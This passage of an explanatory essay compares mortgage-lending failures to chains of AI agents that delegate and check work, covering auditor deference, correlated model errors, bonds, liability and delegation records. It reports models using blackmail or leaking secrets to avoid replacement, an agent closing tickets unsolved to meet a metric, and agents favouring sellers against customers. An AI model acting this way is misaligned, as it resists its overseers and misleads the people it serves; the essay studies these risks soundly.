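When the agents' suspicions were all wrong, the auditor found the error far less often than the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five possible steps, because it almost always chose a step the agents had named. The same auditor could often find the error from the documents. Deleting one line recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the auditor could judge the observations but deferred to the conclusion that came with them.

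The line was useful when the suspicion was right. By the table's figures, deleting it improves the auditor's overall accuracy only if the agents' suspicions are all wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. They were all wrong in 59 percent of the GPT-4.1 mini cases and 27 percent of the Haiku cases, so deletion helped a lot in the first chain and made almost no difference in the second. In a similar experiment with a chain of software suppliers, deleting the line helped when the suspicions were wrong and did no clear harm when they were right.

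Stronger auditors made the same mistake. When every suspicion from the GPT-4.1 mini chain was wrong, GPT-5 found the right step 5 percent of the time with the line and 28 percent without it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 14 and 53 percent.

Arslan also ran the auditor on a mixture of faulty and sound chains, telling it that there might be no error. In 7,996 sound chains where no agent had raised an alarm, it never reported a problem. But where an agent had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent party in 34 percent of the GPT-4.1 mini cases and 63 percent of the Haiku cases. It reported a defect in only about 40 percent of the chains that had one. A clean audit of this kind therefore shows little more than that no earlier agent raised an alarm.

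Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found that models can abandon their own correct work in the same way. They asked models to solve problems after telling them that other AI auditors had agreed on an answer, which was always wrong. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100 to 43 percent on general questions and from 100 to 23 percent on programming tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got worse, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed the false answer. In one comparison, 68 percent of one model's written reasoning was sound, but only 23 percent of its final answers were correct.

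The auditors were made up, and real checkers would rarely all make the same mistake, so the experiment exaggerates the danger for a typical chain. It is closer to a case where several agents have relied on the same false report. The baker's assistant would face this if the purchasing agent and the vetting agent both endorsed a mill because of the same forged certificate.

### Payments and messages between companies

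Companies already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, these agents are beginning to deal with agents at other companies, and some deal with unknown parties on the open internet. A company that runs every agent in a chain can inspect and change all of them. If several companies share a platform with agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, no common authority sets the rules. The programming teams resemble the first arrangement, and the baker's order would fall under one of the other two.

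Several technical standards now support trade and delegation between AI agents. Bansal and colleagues describe Google's Agent2Agent, which lets agents send each other messages directly, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data. Google developed its Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol records a customer's permission for a payment in a cryptographically signed "mandate," so that later changes can be detected.

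A mandate could show whether the baker had authorized an $8,000 deposit, but not whether the vetting agent had asked for trade references. If the mill does not exist, who repays the baker depends on the contracts between the companies, the payment method and the law, not on the signature. In the simulated market, where a payment simply named the offer it accepted, there were no refunds, so the customer bore the whole loss from a bad choice.

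The number of organizations behind a standard shows companies' interest in it, but not how often agents use it to hire one another. The experiments can't show how many links real chains have, because the researchers chose the number. Customers' agents in the Microsoft market dealt directly with the seller, the programming manager handed work down one level, and Arslan's goods passed through six steps. In none of these experiments did one company's agent pay another company's agent to vet a third party, so the baker's chain is still hypothetical, and the results apply only to its individual links.

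## Which causes of the breakdown would recur among AI agents

Five things went wrong in mortgage lending. Firms earned money on volume without bearing losses, buyers relied on a few reported measures, sellers chose loans to suit those measures, checkers relied on one another, and sellers could hide bad loans in bundles. Each depended on conditions that a chain of AI agents may or may not meet.

### A $100 order through three agents

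Suppose the baker orders $100 of flour instead of paying an $8,000 deposit. The assistant, the purchasing agent and the vetting agent come from three different firms, and any of them can check the mill for $1. As in the lending example, 12.5 percent of suppliers are bad and a check catches 80 percent of them. A bad supplier takes the $100 and delivers nothing. If a check exposes it, the baker keeps the money.

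| Checks | Expected loss to bad suppliers | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.50 | $0 | $12.50 |
| One | $2.50 | $1 | $3.50 |
| Two independent checks | $0.50 | $2 | $2.50 |
| Two copies of one model that miss the same cases | $2.50 | $2 | $4.50 |

The first check saves $10 and a second, independent one saves another $2. A third would save only $0.40, so the baker should want two. But a second check by a copy of the same model costs $1 and saves nothing. The baker might not realize this, because the two agents carry different firms' names.

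None of the three firms shares the baker's loss. Suppose the purchasing agent's firm earns a $2 commission on each order that goes through. If its agent checks the mill, the firm pays $1 for the check and loses an average of $0.20 in commission, because the check stops 10 percent of orders. Checking therefore leaves the firm $1.20 worse off, even though it saves the baker $10.

### Payment on volume without exposure to loss

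Brokers and lenders were paid when a loan closed or sold, and the later losses fell on people who could not see how carefully the loans had been made. Both conditions hold in the baker's chain unless contracts make the firms pay for bad orders.

The firm behind an agent can also cut costs by using a cheaper model, which a mortgage lender could not do. According to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), billing customers for the amount of text a model processes creates a severe moral hazard, because it gives the agent's side too little reason to make an effort that customers can't see. Suppose the vetting firm can use a strong model, which costs $1 and catches 80 percent of bad suppliers, or a weak one, which costs $0.20 and catches 30 percent. If the firm had to bear 8 percent of the baker's loss, the weak model would save it $0.30, more than the model costs. Switching to the strong model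 would save another $0.50 but cost another $0.80, so the firm would switch only if it bore at least 12.8 percent of the loss. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* derives a similar switching point for contracts that give the agent a share of the result.

Cheaper computing would make the problem easier to solve. If a check that caught 80 percent of bad suppliers cost one cent, a firm would need to bear only a tenth of a percent of the loss for the check to be worthwhile. But some checks, such as ordering a test sack of flour, will not get much cheaper.

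A loan officer who skipped a phone call saved an hour of their own time, but in an AI chain the incentive to skip a check often belongs to the firm behind the agent. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant might do. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on the models' success rate. A policy that changed the agent's resources, such as computing, raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. The experiment had only 240 runs and involved no real payments, so it could have missed a small effect of wording. But it suggests that the quality of a check depends more on what the firm spends than on what it promises its agent.

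One firm may also own several links in the chain. In the earlier example of four separate checks, the parties would have had to keep 160 percent of the loan between them. A single owner of all four links would need to keep only 40 percent, because the same share would give it a reason to make every check. Demiroglu and James found that loans were better when the lender and sponsor belonged to the same company, which fits this reasoning.

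Common ownership can also work against the customer. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a platform that instructs its agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent who secretly profited from this would breach a duty of loyalty to the customer, but the law seems to allow it when the agent is an AI.

Payment per job is likely to weaken checking when separate firms run the agents in a chain. It should matter less when one firm runs the whole chain and bears the losses from bad results.

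### Does incentive theory describe AI agents?

This conclusion concerns firms, and it is less clear whether the same theory applies to the agents themselves. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose information and interests differ from its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that AI systems meet both conditions. A supervising agent has not read everything its sub-agents have read, cannot interpret the calculations inside them, and usually does not see their reasoning. As evidence of conflicting interests, the paper cites simulations in which models used blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

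On this view, an agent that secretly works against its principal is a case of moral hazard, and one that hides its aims until its developer releases it is a case of adverse selection. Economists have remedies for both. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, the owner of a gold mine cannot see how hard a miner works. Paying a $100 bonus only when the miner finds gold raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

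One objection is that even people don't reliably maximize their own gains, so there is little reason to expect language models to. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train models to optimize an objective, which may make the assumption of maximizing behavior more accurate for models than for people. But this does not establish a conflict of interest, because a developer could train a model to optimize what the customer wants.

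Others, including Tomašev and colleagues, think today's agents mostly lack the private aims that the theory requires. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an artificial agent "has no interests of its own", but its results can still differ from what the principal wanted. The principal can't write down the objective completely, and the agent reads material the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page.

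The disagreement matters because a reward or penalty may not affect an agent without aims. An agent may have no use for points in its operator's records, whereas a miner can spend a bonus. Su argues that a reward motivates an agent only if it changes what the agent can do or gain. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on legal liability for AI agents, addresses the objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. It answers that penalties can work on an agent whether or not it feels anything, as long as it acts in ways that tend to bring about particular results.

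The experiments show that models can follow incentives when those are part of the task, but this is weak evidence that they have aims of their own. Three of the five models in Malenfant's game roughly followed their payoffs, but their assigned objective was to pursue those payoffs. Su added wording to tasks that already had a goal, which may explain why it had so little effect.

A customer can suffer from poor delegation even if the agent has no aims. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) assumes no intentions and treats a shopping agent as a system that turns information into recommendations. If the agent recommends more expensive products to people it infers are wealthy, the customer pays more whatever the reason. A vetting agent might skip trade references because quick, confident answers scored well in training, even if neither the agent nor its firm gains from this. Making the firm bear more of the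 loss would help only if the firm noticed the problem and corrected it.

Principal-agent theory therefore describes the firms in the baker's chain well, but today's agents only partly. If agents acquire lasting aims of their own, customers will have to worry about the agents' incentives as well as the firms'.

### Reliance on a few reported measures

Mortgage investors relied on a few figures because soft information was hard to record. Such information is easier to record in a chain of AI agents. The vetting agent's searches, the pages it read and the messages it sent are already text, so it could easily pass them all on with its score of 87.

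Someone would still have to read them. Rauba and colleagues point out that a person may need longer to review an agent's work than to do the task, and that the written reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer. A supervising model can read much faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long documents. If it processed everything its sub-agents had processed, there would be little reason to delegate. Arslan's auditors had the original observations and still deferred to the one line that named a suspect.

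Companies may also choose to pass on less information. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free-form messages between agents with forms that have fixed fields. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose. The booking agent wrongly assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would have been blank, and the booking agent would have asked for it.

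A form would help the baker in the same way. An empty field for trade references would show that the vetting agent had not obtained any, which a score of 87 would not show. But a form also limits what an agent can report. The form mortgage investors had contained no field for whether a borrower's overtime would end by Christmas. Similarly, an agent that noticed the mill avoiding questions about delivery dates might have nowhere to record it.

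Reliance on a few measures is likely to recur among AI agents, though for a different reason than in lending. Investors could not get most of the missing information, while the baker's assistant could get it but probably would not read it. The problem should therefore be easier to correct than it was in lending.

### Selection to suit the measures

Selection worked in lending because sellers knew which figures buyers used, and buyers learned about bad loans only much later. Agents could face similar measures. Tomašev and colleagues describe registries that would list agents' skills and record how often they complete their tasks. Suppose purchasing agents choose vetting agents by the number of orders that go ahead after their reports. A careful vetting agent approves 90 of 100 candidate suppliers, and on average 2.5 of those 90 are bad. A careless one approves all 100, of which 12.5 are bad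 on average. The careless agent has the better record by this measure, and its firm also saves $100 in checks.

This can happen without anyone planning it. The software that almost eliminated checking in Malenfant's game was only optimizing a score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a simpler example, in which an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes customers' requests without solving them. A mortgage lender usually had to find borrowers who fitted the investors' criteria, or falsify their files, whereas a developer can unintentionally train an agent to fit the measure.

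Using another AI model to rate the agents may not prevent this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A registry that relied on such a judge could give its best ratings to agents that share the judge's mistakes.

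However, the baker would know within days or weeks if no flour arrived, sooner than mortgage investors learned of their losses. Ratings based on deliveries could then reflect the failure. Such ratings would not help with purchases like the repairs in Erlei and Meub's market, where the buyer may never learn whether the work was necessary.

Selection to suit the measures is therefore likely wherever the score decides who gets the work before anyone knows how the work turned out.

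### Checkers that rely on one another

Several parties could have checked a subprime loan, but none could easily see how much checking the others had done. They also used much of the same data, so a second review often repeated the first one's mistakes. Both problems could recur in a chain of AI agents.

Reid and colleagues report that agents tend to assume someone earlier in the chain has approved a request. Each agent may check its own part of a task while none compares the final result with what the user wanted. They cite a study of a system in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticized it. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

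Using the same model at several links adds a problem even if every agent does its check. Let ρ be the correlation between the cases that two checkers miss. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same bad suppliers. Each checker misses 20 percent of bad suppliers, so the chance that both miss one is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. For the $100 order, this makes the expected loss after two checks

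$0.50 + $2 × ρ

The second check therefore saves $2 × (1 − ρ), and it is worth its $1 cost only if ρ is below 0.5.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of correlation in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by asking small open models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. The correlation between errors averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Nobody has tested whether these figures apply to checks on suppliers, but if they did, the baker's results would be as follows.

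| Second checker | ρ | Expected loss | Saved by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| A different model | 0.40 | $1.30 | $1.20 |
| A copy of the same model | 0.68 | $1.86 | $0.64 |
| A copy that misses exactly the same cases | 1 | $2.50 | $0 |

A different model would be worth paying for and a copy would not. Adding more copies does not help much. Begin and colleagues use a formula for the number of independent forecasters to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

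N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies never raises that above 1.5. In the study's simulated markets, accuracy stayed about the same as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40. The study traces much of the correlation to the stage of training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer, which raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models.

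A checker may also be too lenient with its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they did not know whose answer it was.

Choosing a different firm's agent does not guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. One model from Google and one from the AI company Writer, which had no public connection that Kim and colleagues knew of, gave the same answer on nearly 99.9 percent of the questions they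 both got wrong. A customer who hired one agent based on each would have paid for almost the same check twice.

Other evidence suggests that the best models differ more than this. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether work met a list of requirements. Their mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on programming tasks. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. That measure probably exaggerates their shared blind spots. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, they all have the same error without having missed anything.

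Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Another Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of the errors. Adding a second Claude review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. But GPT-5.4 found 64 on its own, so some of the gain came from adding a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

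*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, so some of this agreement has nothing to do with how developers train them. The baker's loss is the same either way, but the way to reduce it depends on the cause. Using a different model helps if two copies share a blind spot, but if a forged certificate could fool every model, the baker needs other evidence, such as a call to the office named on it.

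Checkers in AI chains are likely to rely on one another, and the effect could be worse than in lending. Lenders, sponsors and rating agencies shared data but employed different people, while several agents could all be running the same model and so miss the same errors.

### Bad items hidden in bundles

Sellers of mortgage securities could hide bad loans because investors bought claims on thousands of loans that the sellers had chosen and combined. This cause is unlikely to recur when AI agents make single purchases, such as a baker's order of flour from one mill, because there is no bundle in which to hide a bad item.

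The problem of bad items hidden in a bundle could recur if a firm sold agents' work in bulk. Suppose a vetting firm sells a list of 1,000 approved suppliers and has not checked 25 of them. A buyer who examines a random 50 has about a 27 percent chance of finding none of the 25. This is an ordinary sampling problem, which a buyer could solve by examining the whole list. The kind of concealment that Arora and colleagues described is much harder to detect, but it requires many overlapping products whose payouts depend on how many of their items fail. An insurer that covered losses caused by AI agents and then sold slices of that risk might create something similar, though it is unknown whether anyone will want to do this.

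Losses that arrive together are a more immediate concern. Suppose 1,000 bakers consider the same fraudulent mill, and each one's checker has a 20 percent chance of missing the fraud. If the checkers are independent, the mill defrauds about 200 bakers of $20,000 in total. If they all run the same model and make the same mistakes, the mill has an 80 percent chance of defrauding nobody and a 20 percent chance of taking $100,000 from all 1,000. The average loss is the same, but a firm that had promised to compensate the bakers would need five times as much money if the shared model missed the fraud. Senior CDO investors faced a similar danger when mortgage pools went bad together.

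Shared judgments can also hurt honest suppliers. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants got no interviews. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom every employer was right to reject. But every baker's agent could also refuse an honest mill with an unusual website for the same mistaken reason.

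## Whether the remedies would work for AI agents

Researchers have proposed an AI-agent version of each of the main remedies tried in lending. Most of the proposals are designs or mathematical models, so the best test for now is whether the problems that weakened the lending remedies would also weaken these versions.

| Remedy in lending | Counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|
| The seller keeps part of the risk | An agent's operator deposits a bond and forfeits it if the work proves bad |
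| The seller buys back loans that breach its promises | Each firm is liable for the agents its own agent hires |
| Safe loans are exempt | Certified agents can do more, with fewer restrictions |
| Investors get better loan records | Agents keep signed records of who delegated what |

### A bond in place of a retained share

A vetting firm has no loan to keep a share of, but it can deposit a bond before it starts work. Let c be the cost of a check, d the amount by which the check lowers the chance of a bad outcome, and q the chance that the customer can prove a bad outcome. A firm that skips the check saves c, but its expected loss from a bond of size B rises by d × q × B. Checking therefore pays if

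B ≥ c / (q × d)

In the $100 flour order, a check costs $1 and lowers the chance of a bad supplier by 10 points. If the baker can prove half of the bad outcomes, the bond must be at least 1 / (0.5 × 0.10), or $20. If the baker could prove all of them, $10 would be enough, which matches the 10 percent share the lender in the earlier example had to keep. If only half can be proved, the purchasing firm would need to deposit $24, because checking also costs it an average of $0.20 in lost commission.

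Careful firms sometimes forfeit bonds too, because even a good check misses some bad suppliers. With a $20 bond, a careful firm loses an average of $0.25 per order this way. If the flour takes two weeks to arrive and the firm pays 10 percent a year for capital, tying up the $20 costs another $0.08. A firm that passes on all its costs would charge the baker about $1.33 for a check that saves $10.

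Bonds work less well when bad outcomes are hard to prove. If the baker can prove only one in twenty of them, the bond must be $200. A dishonest baker could then gain $200 by claiming that the flour never came. Paying forfeited bonds to someone else would remove that temptation, but it would also give an honest baker less reason to prove a claim.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the order, so a $20 bond would also make the $1 check worthwhile on the baker's $8,000 deposit. But it would repay almost none of the loss and do little to deter fraud. If the vetting firm worked with a fake mill and took half of the deposit, the bond would have to be more than $8,000 to make the fraud unprofitable at the same chance of proof.

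A bond avoids one of the main weaknesses of putbacks, because the firm hands over the money up front and it is available even if the firm later goes bankrupt. Someone independent has to hold the money and tie each dollar to a single order. Otherwise a firm could pledge the same bond to several customers, as Tricolor allegedly did with its car loans. Bonds could also require a lot of capital. At $20 an order, a firm that vets suppliers for 1,000 orders a day would have $280,000 tied up at any time if the flour takes two weeks to arrive.

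A firm could also insure itself against losing its bonds. It would then have no more reason to check than a sponsor that had hedged its first-loss piece, unless the insurer charged careless firms more or made them bear the first $20 of each loss.

### Paying others to find mistakes

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, describe a protocol in which outsiders look for bad work. A customer publishes a task, and an agent deposits a bond, does the work and publishes the result with its evidence. Anyone can then challenge the result during a set period. A verifier, who has also deposited a bond, decides who is right, and others can challenge that decision too. If the original agent loses, the successful challenger gets a reward from its bond. The bond has to satisfy

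B > F / P

where F is the cost of making a challenge and P is the estimated chance that the result is wrong.

This condition makes challenges profitable, but it doesn't ensure that the original agent does careful work. Suppose a challenge costs $1 and nobody has checked the mills, so 12.5 percent of the vetting reports are wrong. Any bond above $8 then satisfies the condition. With a $9 bond, skipping the check costs the vetting firm at most $0.90 on average and saves it $1, so the firm skips it. Shi and Joo conclude that an agent has no rational reason to cheat, but this follows only if honest work is cheap enough compared with a challenge.

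Challengers also have less reason to examine reports when agents are careful. With a $20 bond, a challenger expects to win $2.50 from an unchecked report but only $0.50 from a checked one. If the vetting firm always checked, nobody would challenge it, and it could then stop checking without being caught. If challengers find every mistake in the reports they examine, then in equilibrium the firm skips a quarter of its checks and challengers examine half of its reports.

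With a bond just above $40, challengers would profit from examining even a careful firm's reports, so they would examine them all and the firm would always check. The firm would lose about $1 per report in forfeited bonds, which would in effect pay for a second check. The baker wanted two independent checks anyway, but challengers that use the vetting firm's model would miss many of the bad mills the firm misses. For a similar reason, Shi and Joo say the verifiers need to be diverse.

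They limit the protocol to tasks where someone can show that a result is wrong at a reasonable cost. Checking whether a mill has a valid food-safety certificate is such a task, but predicting whether the mill will be a reliable supplier is closer to a loan officer's judgement of a borrower. They also suggest paying some challengers to investigate work that few people would otherwise examine. The customer can set the size of the bond, or agents can compete over it, but a customer's agent that looks only at price would probably choose a firm with a small bond.

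Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which a customer who disputes the work has to deposit a matching bond, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles the dispute. The matching bond discourages false claims but also lowers q for honest ones. If the baker had a 40 percent chance of winning $20 and a 60 percent chance of losing $20, a claim would lose $4 on average, so the baker wouldn't make it even if it was justified. The dispute period has to be long enough for problems to appear, but mistakes found after it ends would still damage the agent's reputation.

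Shi and Joo also suggest that customers could trade to hedge any risk left after an audit. If auditors could trade in the same market, they could profit from their own mistakes, much as sponsors could use credit derivatives to bet against the mortgages they had sold.

### One firm that is liable for the whole chain

In a chain where A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. Under the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, B has to check C's work and is liable to A if that work fails. B can then try to recover the money from C. Mortgage putbacks passed back along the chain in much the same way, and often stopped at a firm that had no money or against which no one had made a claim in time.

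Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains. At a point agreed in advance, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens after that point or stop and ask the human customer for new authority. Before the purchasing agent hires the vetting agent, for example, the purchasing agent's operator would have to guarantee the baker's order or have the agent ask the baker what to do.

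A guarantee gives a firm the right incentive if the firm can pay. If the purchasing firm bears the whole loss on a $100 order, it will pay for the same two independent checks that the baker would choose. It would have to charge at least $2.50 on top of its other costs, but the baker wouldn't need to know anything about vetting agents or the models they use.

The guarantee's value depends on the firm's ability to pay, and one shared mistake could trigger all the claims at once. A firm with little capital might offer cheap guarantees because it would go bankrupt instead of paying. So firms would need capital or insurance to back their guarantees, as McCoy and Wachter argued for mortgage lenders.

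Asking the customer to approve an order costs the firm almost nothing, so many firms would prefer it to a $2.50 guarantee. The baker would then bear the loss again, but with a record of having approved the order. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that users risk becoming "liability sponges" when firms rely on them to oversee agents they can't supervise. According to the report, effective oversight requires a user to understand what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time.

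A request could still help if it came rarely and told the baker something useful, such as that nobody had obtained trade references. It also has to come before the agent does something it can't undo. Matanda's *Designing Accountability into the Agentic Economy* gives the example of a purchasing agent that finds a new supplier abroad and places an order without legal review. The parts are already in transit when the staff look at their dashboard.

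### Why partial liability leads to too many handoffs

Firms that bear only part of the loss may also make the chain too long. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation* models this as a game in which a regulator first sets a liability share, γ, the part of the harm from handoffs that developers must bear. Developers then decide where to divide a sequence of tasks between agents. Each division creates a handoff, which can lose context, add to the cost of audits and make it less clear who is responsible for the result.

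For any γ above zero, the developers' choices form an exact potential game, in which a single function measures how much each developer gains by changing its own choice. Developers who keep improving their own positions therefore eventually reach a stable outcome. If the number of handoffs can vary continuously, there is only one such outcome, and Hoshino proves that it has more handoffs than is best for society whenever γ is less than 1.

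A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the first handoff in a job is worth $6 because it lets a specialist do part of the work. The second is worth $3, the third $2, and handoff number k is worth 6/k dollars. Each handoff also causes $2 of harm. Developers keep adding handoffs until the next one is worth less than their share of the harm.

| Developers' share of the harm | Handoffs | Total benefit | Total harm | Net benefit |
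|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | $11.00 | $6 | $5.00 |
| 75% | 4 | $12.50 | $8 | $4.50 |
| 50% | 6 | $14.70 | $12 | $2.70 |
| 25% | 12 | $18.62 | $24 | −$5.38 |

When developers bear a quarter of the harm, they divide the job so much that society as a whole would be better off if one agent did all the work. The developers still gain, because others bear most of the harm.

Hoshino's formula for the welfare loss doesn't depend on the size of the workflow, the agents' productivity or the scale of handoff costs, so a regulator could estimate the loss at a given γ without measuring them.

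Partial liability may be better than full liability if full liability is expensive to enforce. In the example, raising the developers' share from 25 to 50 percent is worth $8.08, but raising it from 75 to 100 percent is worth only $0.50. If that last increase costs more than $0.50 to enforce, the regulator should stop at 75 percent. In Hoshino's model, the best share, γ, is the one at which the benefit of raising it slightly equals the extra cost of enforcement. The remaining loss rises with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost would cut the loss by about three-quarters.

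This result makes cheap proof especially valuable. A purchasing firm that is fully liable on paper but expects to pay in only half of the cases effectively has a γ of 50 percent. Poor records and bankruptcies would lower γ further.

The model is theoretical, and the harm from a real handoff will vary. Sometimes a handoff reduces harm, for example when the purchasing agent hires a second checker that uses a different AI model. A firm with full liability would still pay for that handoff, because it would benefit from the lower loss.

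*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) gives a reason to expect some loss at each handoff. It models agents arranged in levels, each summarizing the findings of the level below. If each summary loses 10 percent of the findings, beyond what is lost because of the amount of material, three levels would deliver 81 percent as many findings as one agent summarizing everything, because the two extra summaries each keep 90 percent. More levels can help only if agents can summarize a limited amount of material with almost no loss. In the baker's case, a long chain may lose the fact that the vetting agent never obtained trade references, even if every agent reports honestly.

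### Certifying agents and chains

Regulators did not require risk retention for mortgages they considered safe. Certifying AI agents could similarly limit strict rules to where they are needed. It would also replace agents' claims about themselves. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) points out that current protocols let agents report their own quality scores, and argues that assigning work by these scores can make results worse.

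*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes testing whether agents follow constraints, reject invented facts and change their position when the evidence calls for it. An agent's weakest result determines its level, and each level limits the total penalties the agent could owe on its open contracts. Higher levels allow riskier activities, such as making contracts independently or hiring other agents.

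An agent may give work only to another agent certified at the level the work requires, and is liable if that agent breaks the rules. The chain ranks no higher than its lowest-ranked agent. If the assistant and the purchasing agent were at level 4 and the vetting agent at level 2, the chain could take only level 2 work. These rules prevent a well-certified firm from winning a contract and passing the work to an unqualified agent.

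The rule does not account for the length of the chain. If each agent handles 95 percent of jobs correctly, mistakes are independent and every step has to go right, a chain of three succeeds 86 percent of the time and a chain of ten 60 percent. Both chains would have the same rank. A better rule would also reduce the rank for each handoff and give no credit for a second checker that runs the same model as the first.

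In Baxi's scheme, an agent's certified score falls over time. If it fell by 2 percent a week, a score of 0.90 would drop below a threshold of 0.80 after about six weeks, and the agent would need a new test. Random audits can lower the agent's level sooner, and changing the model cancels the certificate. These rules would make it harder for a firm to pass the test with a strong model and then switch to a cheap one.

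Fixed thresholds could still encourage firms to do just enough to pass, much as lenders treated borrowers with a credit score of 620 differently from those with 619. Baxi also allows only tasks whose results a machine can verify, which excludes many of the judgements a baker would want help with. His claim that ordinary capability scores are a poor guide to robustness is based on his own tests of seven to nine models, so others would need to confirm it.

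*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that platforms should have to accept certified agents but could refuse the rest, so certification would give an agent access instead of an exemption. The paper considers agents that use a customer's account on a platform, such as a baker's account with an online wholesaler. If the platform can refuse any agent, developers have less reason to invest in good ones. If customers can use any agent they like, developers may spend too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and other people.

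This is probably a better use of certification than exempting agents from bonds. A certified firm would still lose money if its agent did poor work, and the risk of losing access would give it another reason to maintain its standards. The proposal depends on good certifiers, though, and the example of rating agencies suggests that certifiers may be too lenient when the firms seeking approval pay them.

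### Signed records of who delegated what

A customer can't prove a claim without knowing which agents did what. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses an outside tool that returns sensitive data. The log records B's action but not that A started the task or how B chose the tool. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can reconstruct the whole chain.

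Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent sign a report on the agent it hired and pass the report up the chain. Their example report marks a subtask as complete and gives it a quality score of 0.87. The baker's assistant would get a score much like the vetting agent's 87, with a signature that proves who issued it. The signature makes the score harder to deny later but doesn't make it more accurate. Tomašev and colleagues also want a trusted third party to certify how each agent monitors the ones it hires.

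Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, describes a more detailed record. Nelson submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, as a draft that is still in progress. It would work as follows for the baker:

1. The baker signs a receipt that lists what the agent may and may not do, for how long, and a digital fingerprint of the operator's instructions.
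2. A public log that nobody can secretly edit stores the receipt before the agent starts.
3. The agent gives any agent it hires a narrower receipt. The vetting agent might be able to read the mills' records but not pay anyone.
4. Software checks each action against the receipt and blocks anything it doesn't allow.
5. The baker can cancel the receipt, along with all the receipts that depend on it.

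By default, the chain can have at most three handoffs between agents before the user must sign again. A receipt can also commit the operator to a particular model, and the software then blocks the agent if the operator later replaces that model. This would help keep the vetting firm from switching to a weaker model to save money, but it wouldn't make the firm use the better model carefully.

Receipts show what the agents were allowed to do, but the vetting agent could stay within its receipt and never ask for trade references, so the baker would also need a record of the work itself. Operators could wear users down with requests for extra permissions, as Nelson warns. Companies would also have to adopt the system, since the widely used Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent don't pass along proof of an agent's authority, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

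Even a complete record helps only if someone examines it properly, and Arslan's auditors often failed to do so. An auditor might do better by reaching a conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

### What the law supplies now

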